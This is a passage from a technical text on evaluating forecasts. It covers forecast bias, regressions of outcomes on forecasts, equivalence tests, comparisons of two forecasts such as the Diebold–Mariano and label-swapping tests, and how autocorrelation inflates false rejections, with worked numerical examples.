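| July | 2,410 | 2,848 | 438 |
| August | 2,651 | 3,484 | 833 |
| September | 1,711 | 1,739 | 28 |
| October | 841 | 1,108 | 267 |
| November | 629 | 683 | 54 |
| December | 465 | 544 | 79 |

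Over the year the forecasts fell short by 1,956 cases, or 14% of the total. A two-sample t-test gives p = 0.67, and the Mann–Whitney test, the rank test for two unrelated samples, gives about 0.75. Both compare the average shortfall of 163 cases a month with a seasonal swing from under 200 cases to more than 3,000. The paired t-test removes the seasonal swing by subtracting each month's forecast from its observed value, which cuts the standard error from 381 to 76. It gives p = 0.055, and the signed-rank test gives 0.052. The paired tests come much closer to detecting the bias, but none of the four tests is significant at the 5% level.

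### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The table shows a pattern that no test of the average error can detect. The forecast was too high in February and March, when there were few cases, and much too low from June to August, when there were many. Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a regression that captures this kind of error as well as bias. The analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes,

y(t) = a + b·f(t) + v(t),

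where v(t) is the part of the outcome that the line does not explain. The joint null hypothesis is a = 0 and b = 1, so that the best prediction of the outcome, given the forecast, is the forecast itself. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts vary too little, and a slope below 1 means that they vary too much.

The direction of the regression matters. In the example with φ = 0.5, regressing outcomes on the best forecast gives a slope of 1 in a long record, but regressing the forecast on the outcomes gives a slope of 0.25, because the forecast has a quarter of the outcomes' variance. An analyst who reversed the variables would reject the best forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts because forecasts are predictors by definition and are available before the outcomes.

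The regression also divides the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − b)²·var(f) + (1 − r²)·var(y),

where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The last term is the error that would remain after the best straight-line correction of the forecasts. For the Liaoning record, the fitted line has an intercept of −105 and a slope of 1.27. Of the mean squared error of 90,000, bias contributes 26,600, the wrong slope 43,100 and the remaining scatter 20,300. More than three quarters of the squared error was therefore correctable with hindsight, and the largest part came from underestimating the seasonal swing.

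The joint test of a = 0 and b = 1 gives p = 0.0006, while the signed-rank test gave 0.052. The exact value of 0.0006 is not very reliable, because the test assumes independent residuals with constant variance, and this record has only one summer peak, with July and August largely determining the slope. Diebold and Lopez also warn that the residuals may be autocorrelated in forecasts more than one step ahead. The fitted slope still describes a fault in the 2024 forecasts that the average error does not show.

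Mincer and Zarnowitz found similar faults in business forecasts of the American economy. One set of gross national product forecasts for 1953 to 1963 averaged $459.9 billion, against an actual average of $458.1 billion, so it had almost no bias. But its slope was 0.925, and the slope term accounted for 55% of its mean squared error. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the same joint test to quarterly surveys of forecasters going back to 1968. The results were very unfavourable for inflation forecasts, which tended to be too low, and much better for several other variables.

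A forecast can satisfy the regression's null hypothesis and still be of little use. If φ is 0.1, the best forecast has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 but explains only 1% of the variance of the outcomes. The null hypothesis is again "no difference", so a bad forecast passes more easily when the record is short or noisy.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the forecast is unacceptable, meaning that its bias exceeds a stated tolerance. Robinson and Froese describe this as flipping the burden of proof back onto the model. With few data, the test usually fails to reject the null, so the analyst cannot claim that the bias is within the tolerance.

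The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. The analyst first chooses a tolerance Δ, the largest bias that would not matter in practice, then tests whether the mean error is below +Δ and whether it is above −Δ. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the bias is within the tolerance. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean error lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

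The twelve-error record has a mean of 5 and a standard error of 1.63. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval would be

5 ± 1.796 × 1.63, or 2.1 to 7.9,

where 1.796 is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. Suppose the shop can live with an average error of 10 units in either direction. The interval lies inside −10 to 10, so the record supports the claim that the bias is tolerable. The one-sided p-values are 0.005 for the upper limit and far below 0.001 for the lower one. With a tolerance of 6 units, the interval extends past the upper limit, the p-value there is 0.28, and the record does not support the claim. Any tolerance under 7.9 fails. Autocorrelation would widen the interval and could undermine even the claim about 10 units.

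An ordinary t-test on the same record gave p = 0.011, so a forecast can be significantly biased and also equivalent to an unbiased one within ±10. These results are consistent because the bias is probably real but small enough for the shop to ignore. Tomek and colleagues discuss such results as a reason to distinguish statistical from practical significance.

Having only five observations no longer helps the forecast with errors of 47 to 55. Its 90% interval runs from 47.3 to 53.5, so it would pass only with a tolerance of more than half the outcome. A short record does make it harder for a good forecast to pass. If the errors had the same spread as the twelve-error record and a mean of exactly zero, the smallest tolerance the forecast could pass with would be ±5.4 for five errors and ±1.3 for fifty.

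The result depends on the tolerance, so the analyst should choose it before seeing the errors and give a reason. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average effects on blood levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Forecasting has no such standard, so the natural guide is the consequences of the decision. Robinson (2025), in the software manual *Package {equivalence}*, cites a scale on which a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations is strict and 0.5 is liberal. That scale suits forecasts badly because it allows a wider tolerance when the errors are noisier. Half a standard deviation is about 0.6 units for the good alternating forecast at the start of this section and 58 for the bad one. Robinson also notes that the 2004 paper omitted a square root from the cut-off of its paired test, so anyone programming that test should not copy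 the formula from the paper.

Setting a tolerance for the average error still tests only for bias. After several hundred months, the forecast with errors near ±100 would probably have an average error within 10 units of zero and pass. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, extended the method to individual predictions using the regression of observations on predictions. The analyst sets one tolerance for the intercept, to test for bias, and another for the slope, to test whether predictions and observations rise in proportion. By default, Robinson's software allows the slope to differ from 1 by up to 25%. The 90% interval for the slope in the Liaoning record runs from 1.16 to 1.37, so the record does not establish that the slope is within 25% of 1.

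Forecasts can have a slope near 1 and still scatter widely, so an analyst who cares about the size of the errors should set a tolerance for the mean absolute error. A single one-sided test is enough because only large errors count against the forecast. *Equivalence Tests* also describes this variant. In the twelve-error record, the mean absolute error is 6.5 with a standard error of 1.04. If the errors are again treated as independent, the upper 95% limit is 6.5 + 1.796 × 1.04, or 8.4. The record therefore supports the claim that the forecast misses by less than 10 units on average, but not that it misses by less than 8. This calculation is the most direct test in this section of whether the forecast is accurate enough.

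### When the signed-rank test is the right tool

The signed-rank test remains useful for testing whether a forecast is biased when the record is short and the errors are roughly symmetric and independent, with occasional extreme values. Annual government budget forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. Campbell and Ghysels (1995), in *Federal Budget Projections*, used exact non-parametric tests to look for bias in the budget figures the American president submits to Congress each January.

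More records fail the independence condition than fail the others, and the twelve two-month-ahead errors in the running example probably fail it. For such records, the time-series software JDemetra+ tests the average error using a variance that allows for autocorrelation.

The signed-rank test can also check for the kind of fault that the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression detects. Diebold and Lopez describe how to test whether one-step errors are related to information the forecaster already had, such as last month's sales. For each date, the analyst subtracts a typical value from the known variable and multiplies the result by the forecast error, then runs the signed-rank test on the products. If the forecaster used the information well and the errors are symmetric, the products are centred on zero. If the forecast tends to be too low after strong months and too high after weak ones, most of the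 products are positive. Campbell and Ghysels use the variable's median up to each date as the typical value, so the calculation never uses future information. In their simulations of a closely related test, which multiplies each error by an earlier one, the signed-rank version did nearly as well as a regression when the errors were normal and far better when they included extreme values.

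## Comparing two forecasts of the same series

An equivalence test can show that a forecast misses by less than some tolerance, but someone has to choose the tolerance. Comparing the forecast with a second forecast of the same outcomes avoids that choice. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines accuracy as the agreement between forecasts and observations, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference is usually a forecast that takes no expertise to produce, such as random chance, persistence (the naive forecast) or climatology (the long-run average for the time of year).

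A simple benchmark can be hard to beat. *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (DelSole and Tippett, 2016) compared twelve climate models and a regression on forecasts of sea surface temperature in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. The regression predicts a later month's temperature as a linear function of the current month's (DelSole, 2018, *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*). It was significantly more accurate than every model except one, which it equalled.

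A lower average error in one sample does not prove that a forecast is better. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sets of U.S. inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. Even if the two were equally accurate in the long run, one would have a lower error in any given sample.

### Two error series in one column

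The loss differential turns the two error series into one column of numbers, with positive values favouring forecast 2, so an analyst can run any single-column test on it. Under squared loss the differential factorizes:

d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)² = (f₂(t) − f₁(t)) × (e₁(t) + e₂(t)).

When the two forecasts for a month agree, their difference in loss is zero, however large their errors. The average difference therefore tends to depend mostly on the months in which the forecasts are far apart.

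Suppose a second forecaster had issued numbers exactly 5 units higher than those behind the twelve-error record. Each of the second forecaster's errors is then 5 lower, and the formula reduces to d(t) = 10e₁(t) − 25. In date order the differentials are

65, 85, 95, 55, 15, 75, 35, −35, −75, −5, −55, 45.

The mean of the squared-error differentials is 25, the difference between the two forecasts' mean squared errors of 54.17 and 29.17. If the differentials were independent, a t-test on them would give p = 0.15.

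The t-test for bias, which compares the mean error with zero, gave p = 0.011 on the same errors. Raising a forecast by 5 reduces the squared error only in months when the original error was above 2.5, so comparing the two forecasts' squared errors amounts to testing whether the mean error is 2.5. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the first forecast runs low, but much weaker evidence that the higher forecast is more accurate.

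### Scores that share their outcomes

An analyst might instead calculate an accuracy score for each forecast and compare the scores as if they came from separate samples. This usually makes real differences harder to detect, because the same unexpected outcomes tend to cause errors in both forecasts.

Suppose one forecast has absolute errors of 1 to 12, as in the running record, and a rival is exactly 1 unit closer every month. The mean absolute errors are 6.5 and 5.5. A two-sample t-test gives p = 0.50, because a difference of 1 is small compared with the spread within each set of errors. But the sign test on the differentials gives p = 0.0005, because the rival is closer in all twelve months.

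Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, give a formula for the effect. If each forecast's daily scores have standard deviation σ, and the two sets of scores have correlation ρ, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the mean scores over n days extends on either side by

√(2(1 − ρ)) × 1.96σ/√n.

In one example, two models forecast temperature for 59 days, with mean absolute errors of 3.8 and 2.9 degrees. The daily absolute errors have a standard deviation σ of about 2.4 degrees and a correlation ρ of 0.2 between the models. The interval for the difference of 0.9 degrees extends 0.77 degrees on either side and excludes zero, even though the separate intervals for the two models overlap, which many readers would take to mean no significant difference. With ρ = 0.875, the interval for the difference would extend 0.31 degrees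 on either side. The formula for these intervals assumes that errors are independent from one day to the next, which is doubtful for daily weather.

*Comparing Forecast Skill* (DelSole and Tippett, 2014) showed that this problem affects tests commonly used in climate science. Tests that ignore the shared outcomes are biased towards finding no difference, and the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. Its size depends on a few quantities that an analyst can estimate from the data, including the sample size and the correlations between the forecasts and their errors. DelSole gives an example from the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which the panel used an F-test to compare the errors of decadal forecasts that started from observed conditions with those of forecasts that did not. DelSole warns that modellers may have missed real improvements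 in this way.

A similar problem affects correlation skill, the correlation between forecasts and observations, which cannot be calculated for a single date and so gives no loss differential. *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues) compares two sets of summer temperature forecasts over 17 years, one started from average soil and snow conditions and the other from the actual conditions that year. In western Africa, the correlation skill of the two sets differed by only 0.06, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. A test that treated them as independent gave p = 0.37, but a test that accounted for the correlation between them found a significant difference at the 5% level. The paper cautions that the two forecasts were nearly the same, so the improvement may have no practical value.

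### Equal average loss

The null hypothesis of the Diebold–Mariano test is that the two forecasts have the same expected loss, so that the mean loss differential is zero:

E[d(t)] = 0.

The test statistic is the average differential divided by its standard error, and in a long record it follows a normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true. The standard error is difficult to estimate when the differentials are autocorrelated, and a later section describes methods for doing so.

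Diebold states the test's single assumption in three parts. The differential has the same mean at every date, the covariance between two of its values depends only on how far apart they are, and its variance is finite and greater than zero. The errors need not be normal or unbiased, and the two forecasts may be correlated with each other. The analyst does not need to know how the forecasts were made, and they may come from a survey, a market price or a person's judgement.

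Diebold admits that the assumption is probably never exactly true, but gives reasons to expect it to be a good approximation. Forecasters try to remove predictable patterns from their errors, and a pattern that remains may affect both forecasts. Suppose each forecast's loss is the sum of a stable part of its own and a common part x(t), which drifts upwards as the market becomes harder to predict. Neither loss has a constant mean, but subtracting one from the other removes x(t) and leaves a stable differential.

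The cancellation fails if only one forecaster adapts to the new market. The average differential then combines a period when the forecasts were equally accurate with a period when one was better, so it doesn't accurately describe either period. Diebold recommends plotting the differential and checking it for trends and breaks, which an analyst can do in a few minutes even with a short record.

### Average loss, number of wins and symmetry

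The sign test and the signed-rank test also use the loss differentials, but with different null hypotheses. The sign test's null is that each forecast is equally likely to have the smaller loss on any date, which is equivalent to a median differential of zero if there are no ties. The signed-rank test's null is again that the differentials are distributed symmetrically about zero.

Suppose the loss is measured in money, and the twelve monthly differentials are 1, 2, 3, ..., 11 and −66. Forecast 2 cost less than forecast 1 in each of the first eleven months, for a total saving of 66, but cost 66 more in the twelfth, so the mean differential is zero.

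| Test | Null hypothesis | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | The mean differential is zero | 1 |
| Sign test | Each forecast is equally likely to win | 0.006 |
| Signed-rank test | The differentials are symmetric about zero | 0.034 |

For the sign test, 26 of the 4,096 sign patterns have eleven or more differentials on the same side. For the signed-rank test, the one negative differential has rank 12. The negative ranks sum to 12 or less in 70 patterns, and counting both tails doubles this to 140.

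The mean matters to a shop that pays for every miss, because its total cost is the average cost times the number of months. The mean favors neither forecast, although a p-value of 1 does not establish that they are equally good. If the differentials were independent, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about −13 to 13, and one very large miss is little evidence of how often such misses happen. The number of wins matters to someone who only has to be closer than a competitor in a given month, by any margin, and that person has good reason to choose forecast 2.

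It is harder to think of a user whose losses depend on the ranks of the differentials. If the last differential were −660 instead of −66, forecast 2's average loss would be 49.5 a month higher than forecast 1's, but the sign test and the signed-rank test would still favour forecast 2 with the same p-values. The signed-rank result is most useful to someone who wants to know whether the two forecasts are interchangeable, because the differentials of interchangeable forecasts are symmetric.

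DelSole argues that equally skilful forecasts each have a 50% chance of winning, regardless of how one measures skill. This holds if equal skill means that the forecasts are interchangeable or that they win equally often. It does not hold if equal skill means equal mean squared error, as the table shows. DelSole and Tippett's conclusions about climate models therefore concern how often one model beats another.

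Diebold and Lopez also point out that the median of the differentials, which the sign test's null sets to zero, can differ from the difference between the median losses. If forecast 1 has losses of 1, 2 and 9 on three dates and forecast 2 has losses of 2, 3 and 1, both have a median loss of 2. But the differentials are −1, −1 and 8, and their median is −1 because forecast 1 had the smaller loss on two of the three dates.

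Squared loss makes skewed differentials common because it magnifies occasional large misses. Suppose forecast 1 always misses by 5, for a loss of 25. Forecast 2 misses by 4 in nine months out of ten and by 10.3 in the tenth, for losses of 16 and 106. Both have a mean squared error of 25, but the differential is 9 in nine months and −81 in the tenth. In a long record, the signed-rank test would favour forecast 2 almost every time, the same failure that occurred with skewed data in Urbano's simulations. Under absolute loss, forecast 2 is better, with an average miss of about 4.6 against 5. Analysts who switch from squared to absolute errors to reduce the skew therefore also change which forecast they prefer.

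### Forecasts and the models that produce them

Diebold insists that his test compares forecasts, not models. The distinction matters in DelSole and Tippett's El Niño results, where the ranking of the forecasts depended on how they were corrected as well as on the model. In their 2014 paper, the American Climate Forecast System version 2 (CFSv2) was one of two models that had smaller squared errors than the other single models more often than not. For their 2016 paper, they corrected each model by its average error from 1982 to 1998 and compared the forecasts from 1999 onwards. After only a few years of these forecasts, every other model was significantly more accurate than CFSv2. Climate scientists attribute this to new satellite data, which entered CFSv2's starting conditions in October 1998 and shifted its errors, so the correction from earlier years no longer fitted.

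The same distinction arises whenever a forecaster estimates a model's parameters from data. Suppose a series is pure noise around zero with variance σ². Model A always forecasts zero, and model B forecasts a constant, which it estimates as the average of the last R observations. The models are nested, because A is a special case of B with the constant fixed at zero. At the true value of the constant, the two models make identical forecasts, so the null hypothesis of equal accuracy holds for the models. It doesn't hold for their actual forecasts, because the noise in B's estimate raises its mean squared error to σ²(1 + 1/R), which is 5% higher than A's when R = 20.

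West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed tests of the version of the null hypothesis that concerns models, correcting for error in estimating their parameters. Diebold and Lopez note that when the estimation period is long relative to the forecast period, this error is negligible and West's statistic coincides with the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Corradi, Swanson and Olivetti (2001) found that the standard test can also be used with squared-error loss for a class of models that may include long-run relations between series.

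Nested models need separate treatment. As model B's estimation sample grows, its constant approaches zero and its forecasts approach A's, so the variance of the differential shrinks towards zero, which the Diebold–Mariano assumption rules out. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the distribution of the test statistics for nested models in 2001. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* describes the result as burdensome to compute, because the distribution is not normal and its critical values depend on details such as the relative size of the first estimation sample. For models that may overlap, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio, which removes the need to test for overlap first.

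Diebold thinks most of this effort is misplaced. In his view, an analyst who wants to know which model is true should fit both to all the data, because holding some back for forecasting wastes information. The analyst can then compare the models with an F-test or an information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. He accepts that forecast comparisons are useful for learning how well methods predicted in the past.

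Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, reply that forecasters face a different problem because a good model can forecast badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely or change over time. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, including the model, the estimation procedure and the window of data used. If the window has a limited length, old observations drop out, so B's estimate never settles at zero and the variance of the differential does not vanish. The same test then works for nested and non-nested models.

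This is also the only practical choice for most users of published forecasts. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) observe that West's corrections require knowing the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample, which forecast providers seldom disclose. They propose a test that takes the largest average differential over many short windows, chosen so that estimation error becomes negligible within each window. The test is also meant to detect short periods when one forecast is better, though its theory relies on a long record.

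### Knowing in advance which forecast will win

Two forecasts can have equal average losses even if each is predictably better under certain conditions. Suppose forecast 2's loss is 10 lower than forecast 1's in the six months that follow a rise in sales, and 10 higher in the six that follow a fall. The mean loss differential is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test does not reject equal accuracy. Someone who knows whether sales have just risen or fallen can still choose the better forecast every month.

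Giacomini and White test a stricter null hypothesis, that the expected differential is zero given everything known at the forecast origin. In the simplest version, the analyst regresses the differential on a constant and a variable known at that date. With only the constant, the regression reproduces the Diebold–Mariano test. In the example, adding an indicator for a recent rise in sales gives a slope of 20, so the null hypothesis does not hold.

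Demetrescu and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular American survey. Its forecasts were more accurate than simple statistical ones mainly during recessions and were about equally accurate in calmer times. A forecaster could act on this only by recognizing a recession when it began.

The conditional test allows the data to change over time, but not to drift without limit as a random walk does. A drawback is that the result depends on which variables the analyst tries. A short record cannot support many variables, and trying several until one gives a significant result would produce false discoveries.

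### Swapping the labels

Luger (2004), in *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, starts from the idea that if two forecasts are equally good, it should not matter which one is labeled "forecast 1". His null hypothesis is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that (e₁, e₂) has the same joint distribution as (e₂, e₁). Swapping the labels on one date reverses the sign of that date's differential without changing its size. Under the null, the differential's distribution is therefore symmetric about zero, even when the two forecasts are strongly correlated.

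The test compares the sum of the differentials with the sums under all possible swaps. For the rival forecast that is always 5 higher, the sum is 300. Of the 4,096 ways to swap labels over twelve months, 644 give a sum at least as far from zero, so p = 0.16, close to the 0.15 from the t-test. For longer records, Luger draws swaps at random, counts the observed record as one more draw, and uses the share of draws at least as extreme as the observed one as the p-value. The test's size is exact even with 100 draws.

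Luger simulated records of 8 to 64 forecasts, with 5,000 replications for each setting. At a stated level of 5%, the original Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true null more than 20% of the time in some of the two-step settings. The label-swapping test's rejection rate stayed within the stated level in every setting. For one-step forecasts, its power was almost the same as that of a Diebold–Mariano test with corrected critical values. It was slightly lower for two-step forecasts, where he had to split the record to deal with autocorrelation.

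Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal average loss, so a rejection in a short record may reflect a difference in the shape of the errors. The label-swapping test is still less sensitive to skew than the signed-rank test, because it sums the differentials rather than their ranks. In the example with eleven small gains and one loss of 66, the sum is zero and p = 1. In a long record of independent differentials with finite variance, the test is approximately valid for the mean even if the differentials are skewed.

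Luger used the test to compare forecasts constrained by a theory of interest rates with forecasts from an unrestricted regression. No test rejected the null hypothesis for US Treasury bills. He concluded that real forecasts can have exchangeable errors, but failing to reject the null is not enough to show that.

### Comparing whole error distributions

Hassani and Silva (2015), in *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov Based Test*, compare the full distributions of the two forecasts' absolute or squared errors. For every size x, they calculate the share of each forecast's errors that are no larger than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The two-sided test's null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, and the one-sided version tests whether one forecast's errors are generally smaller.

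Comparing the full distributions of errors can show differences that an average hides, such as when two forecasts have the same mean squared error but one has rarer and larger misses. Hassani and Silva report that their test had much higher power than the Diebold–Mariano test in some simulations. With 32 errors from a normal distribution and 32 from a Cauchy, their test rejected 61% of the time at the 10% level, against 32% for a small-sample version of the Diebold–Mariano test. This comparison favours their test, though, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean squared error, which violates an assumption of the Diebold–Mariano test.

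The test ignores the dates and treats the two sets of errors as separate samples, so it has the problem that DelSole and Tippett describe. In the example with absolute errors of 1 to 12, the largest gap between the shares is one twelfth and the p-value is 1, even though the rival forecast is 1 unit closer every month. Hassani and Silva state that autocorrelation does not affect their test, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calculation assumes independent observations, and their published tables for true null hypotheses cover only errors that are independent over time.

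One of their applications also shows the problem with choosing a test's direction after seeing the data. They compared two methods, using ten forecasts of American imports from each, and one method's root mean squared error was 54% lower than the other's. The Diebold–Mariano test gave p = 0.30 and their two-sided test gave 0.17. They then ran the one-sided test in favour of the method with the lower error, obtained 0.08, and declared a significant difference at the 10% level. Because they chose the direction after seeing the data, the one-sided p-value should be doubled to 0.16, which is not significant at that level.

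## What autocorrelation does to the tests, and repairs that thin or group the record

The p-values so far for the twelve-error record assume that the errors are independent, but two-month-ahead errors are usually autocorrelated. An analyst can estimate the effect of this dependence and adjust the test, though this is difficult with a short record. Alternatively, the analyst can keep only dates that are far apart, or average neighbouring dates into blocks, until an ordinary test is justified.

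### Where the autocorrelation comes from

Overlap between forecast periods correlates the errors of an optimal h-step forecast only up to lag h − 1. Real forecasts are rarely optimal. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, which describes a software package for comparing forecasts, explain that correlation may last longer because of suboptimal forecasts, the estimation of model parameters, and misspecified models.

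A forecaster who reacts too slowly shows how this happens. Let sales follow a random walk, and let the forecaster change each one-month-ahead forecast by only half of the last error. The next error is then

e(t+1) = ½e(t) + u(t+1),

where u(t+1) is the new shock. Half of each error carries over into the next month, a quarter into the month after, and so on. This is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus new noise, and its autocorrelation at lag k is ρ to the power k. The naive forecast of the same series would have no autocorrelation one step ahead.

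If a forecaster estimates a model's parameters once and uses them for two years, the same estimation mistakes affect all 24 monthly errors. Slow changes in the market have a similar effect. When a competitor closes, a shop may sell more than its model predicts for half a year, until the model catches up. The seven positive errors at the start of the twelve-error record could reflect an episode like this, but the record is too short to distinguish a temporary episode from a lasting bias.

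Loss differentials often have weaker autocorrelation than the forecast errors. Under squared loss, each differential is the gap between the two forecasts multiplied by the sum of their errors. If the gap and the sum each average zero and are independent of each other, the autocorrelation of the differentials at any lag is the product of the autocorrelations of the gap and the sum. For example, if both have an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag 1, the differentials have an autocorrelation of 0.25. If the gap is also uncorrelated from month to month, the differentials have no autocorrelation, however persistent the errors are.

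This does not always happen. When the second forecaster in the earlier example issued numbers exactly 5 units higher every month, the constant gap made each differential 10e₁(t) − 25. This is a straight-line function of the errors, so it has the same autocorrelation as they do. The differentials can also be autocorrelated because economic conditions persist, as with the survey forecasts that were better than simple statistical ones mainly during recessions.

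### The variance of an average

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. A record of n errors, each with variance σ², has n variances on the diagonal and 2(n − k) covariances between errors k dates apart. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error:

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)ρₖ],

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k and the sum runs from lag 1 to lag n − 1. In a long record, the bracket approaches

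V = 1 + 2Σρₖ.

This is the variance inflation, the factor by which autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the mean. For a first-order autoregression the autocorrelations ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on add up to ρ/(1 − ρ), which gives

V = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, V is 3, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of √3 and the t-statistic is too large by the same factor.

The effective sample size, n/V, is the number of independent errors that would estimate the mean as precisely as the autocorrelated ones do. For naive forecasts of a random walk, the autocorrelation at lag j is (h − j)/h. These autocorrelations sum to (h − 1)/2, so V equals h. Ten years of monthly forecasts made a year ahead contain 120 errors but give only about as much precision as ten independent ones, one for each non-overlapping year.

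Negative autocorrelation makes the ordinary tests reject too rarely. If a forecaster overcorrects after every miss, positive and negative errors tend to alternate, and V falls below 1.

### Ranks and signs give little protection

The sign test uses only the signs of the errors, and signs are less correlated than the errors themselves. If two normal errors with mean zero have correlation r, the probability that they share a sign is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which makes the correlation between their signs (2/π)arcsin(r). A correlation of 0.5 between errors becomes one third between signs. For a first-order autoregression, the variance inflation of the sign test is therefore

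V = 1 + 2Σ(2/π)arcsin(ρᵏ).

The signed-rank test needs one more step. Its statistic W⁺ equals the number of pairs of errors with a positive sum, if each error also forms a pair with itself. How much one error contributes depends on how many of the others are larger than its negative. When the errors are symmetric about zero, this is the error's percentile in their distribution, so in a long record the test in effect averages percentiles. For normal errors, percentiles have a correlation of (6/π)arcsin(r/2), which is 0.48 when r is 0.5. The inflation is

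V = 1 + 2Σ(6/π)arcsin(ρᵏ/2),

which is almost as large as for the t-test.

Tran (1988), in *Rank Order Statistics for Time Series Models*, derived limit theorems for rank statistics of this kind when the dependence between dates weakens as the time between them increases. In a long record, a two-sided test at the 5% level that ignores autocorrelation rejects a true null hypothesis with probability 2Φ(−1.96/√V), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for normal errors that follow a first-order autoregression.

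| ρ | V, t-test | V, signed-rank | V, sign test | False rejections, t-test | Signed-rank | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.31 | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 9.00 | 8.73 | 6.39 | 51% | 51% | 44% |

Switching from a t-test to a signed-rank test does almost nothing to correct for autocorrelated errors. The sign test is somewhat less affected, but its false rejection rate of 20% is still four times the stated level.

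*N = 1 Designs* (Toothaker, Banz and colleagues, 1983) reports rejection rates that Gastwirth and Rubin published in 1971 for an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.4. At a stated level of 5%, the t-test and the signed-rank test both rejected 14% of the time and the sign test 11%. These rates match the formulas for one-sided tests. The formulas for two-sided tests give 20%, 19% and 15%, so an analyst who applies the 1971 figures to a two-sided test will underestimate how often it falsely rejects.

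### The twelve errors again

To estimate the autocorrelation at lag k, the analyst subtracts the mean from every error, multiplies each deviation by the one k dates later, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared deviations. The deviations in the twelve-error record are

4, 6, 7, 3, −1, 5, 1, −6, −10, −3, −8, 2,

and their squares sum to 350. The products at lag 1 sum to 176 and those at lag 2 to 105, so the autocorrelations are 0.50 and 0.30. At lag 3 the estimate is only 0.07.

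An optimal two-month-ahead forecast could produce the first of these values, at lag 1, but not the second, at lag 2. The lag-2 value is weak evidence that the forecast is not optimal, because its standard error when estimated from twelve such errors is about 0.35. If only the lag-1 autocorrelation is nonzero, V is 2 and the effective sample size is 6. If the errors follow a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.5, which would produce 0.25 at lag 2, V is 3 and the effective sample size is 4.

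With an effective sample size of 4, the standard error of the mean rises from 1.63 to 2.82 and the t-statistic falls from 3.07 to 1.77. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives a p-value of 0.17, up from 0.011. The same adjustment to the signed-rank test divides its standardized score of 2.35 by √2.92 and also gives a p-value of about 0.17. With an effective sample size of 6, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.08. The evidence of bias is no longer significant at either effective sample size, although 5 is still the best estimate of the average error.

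Even 0.17 may be too low, because it relies on an autocorrelation estimated from twelve numbers.

### Short records hide their autocorrelation

Estimated autocorrelations are usually too low in short records because the analyst measures deviations from the record's own mean. If most of the errors fall on one side of their true average, the sample mean shifts to that side, and the deviations from it show less of the run. Deviations from the sample mean always add up to zero, so the estimated autocorrelations at lags 1 to n − 1 always add up to −½. The formula V = 1 + 2Σρₖ therefore gives zero for any record when it includes every lag, as it would with all eleven estimates for the twelve-error record.

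Limiting the sum to a few lags, or assuming a first-order autoregression, avoids this result but leaves some of the bias. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, measured the remaining bias for climate scientists, who commonly put an estimated effective sample size into the t-test. For each combination of record length and ρ, they simulated 1,000 autoregressive records with a true mean of zero. With 15 observations and ρ = 0.6, the true effective sample size was 4.3, but the average estimate was 7.8. With ρ = 0.9, the true value was 1.6 and the average estimate was 5.1. The table shows how often the adjusted t-test rejected at a stated level of 5%.

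| Observations | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.7% | 16.9% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 8.3% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| 60 | 7.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| 120 | 5.1% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| 240 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

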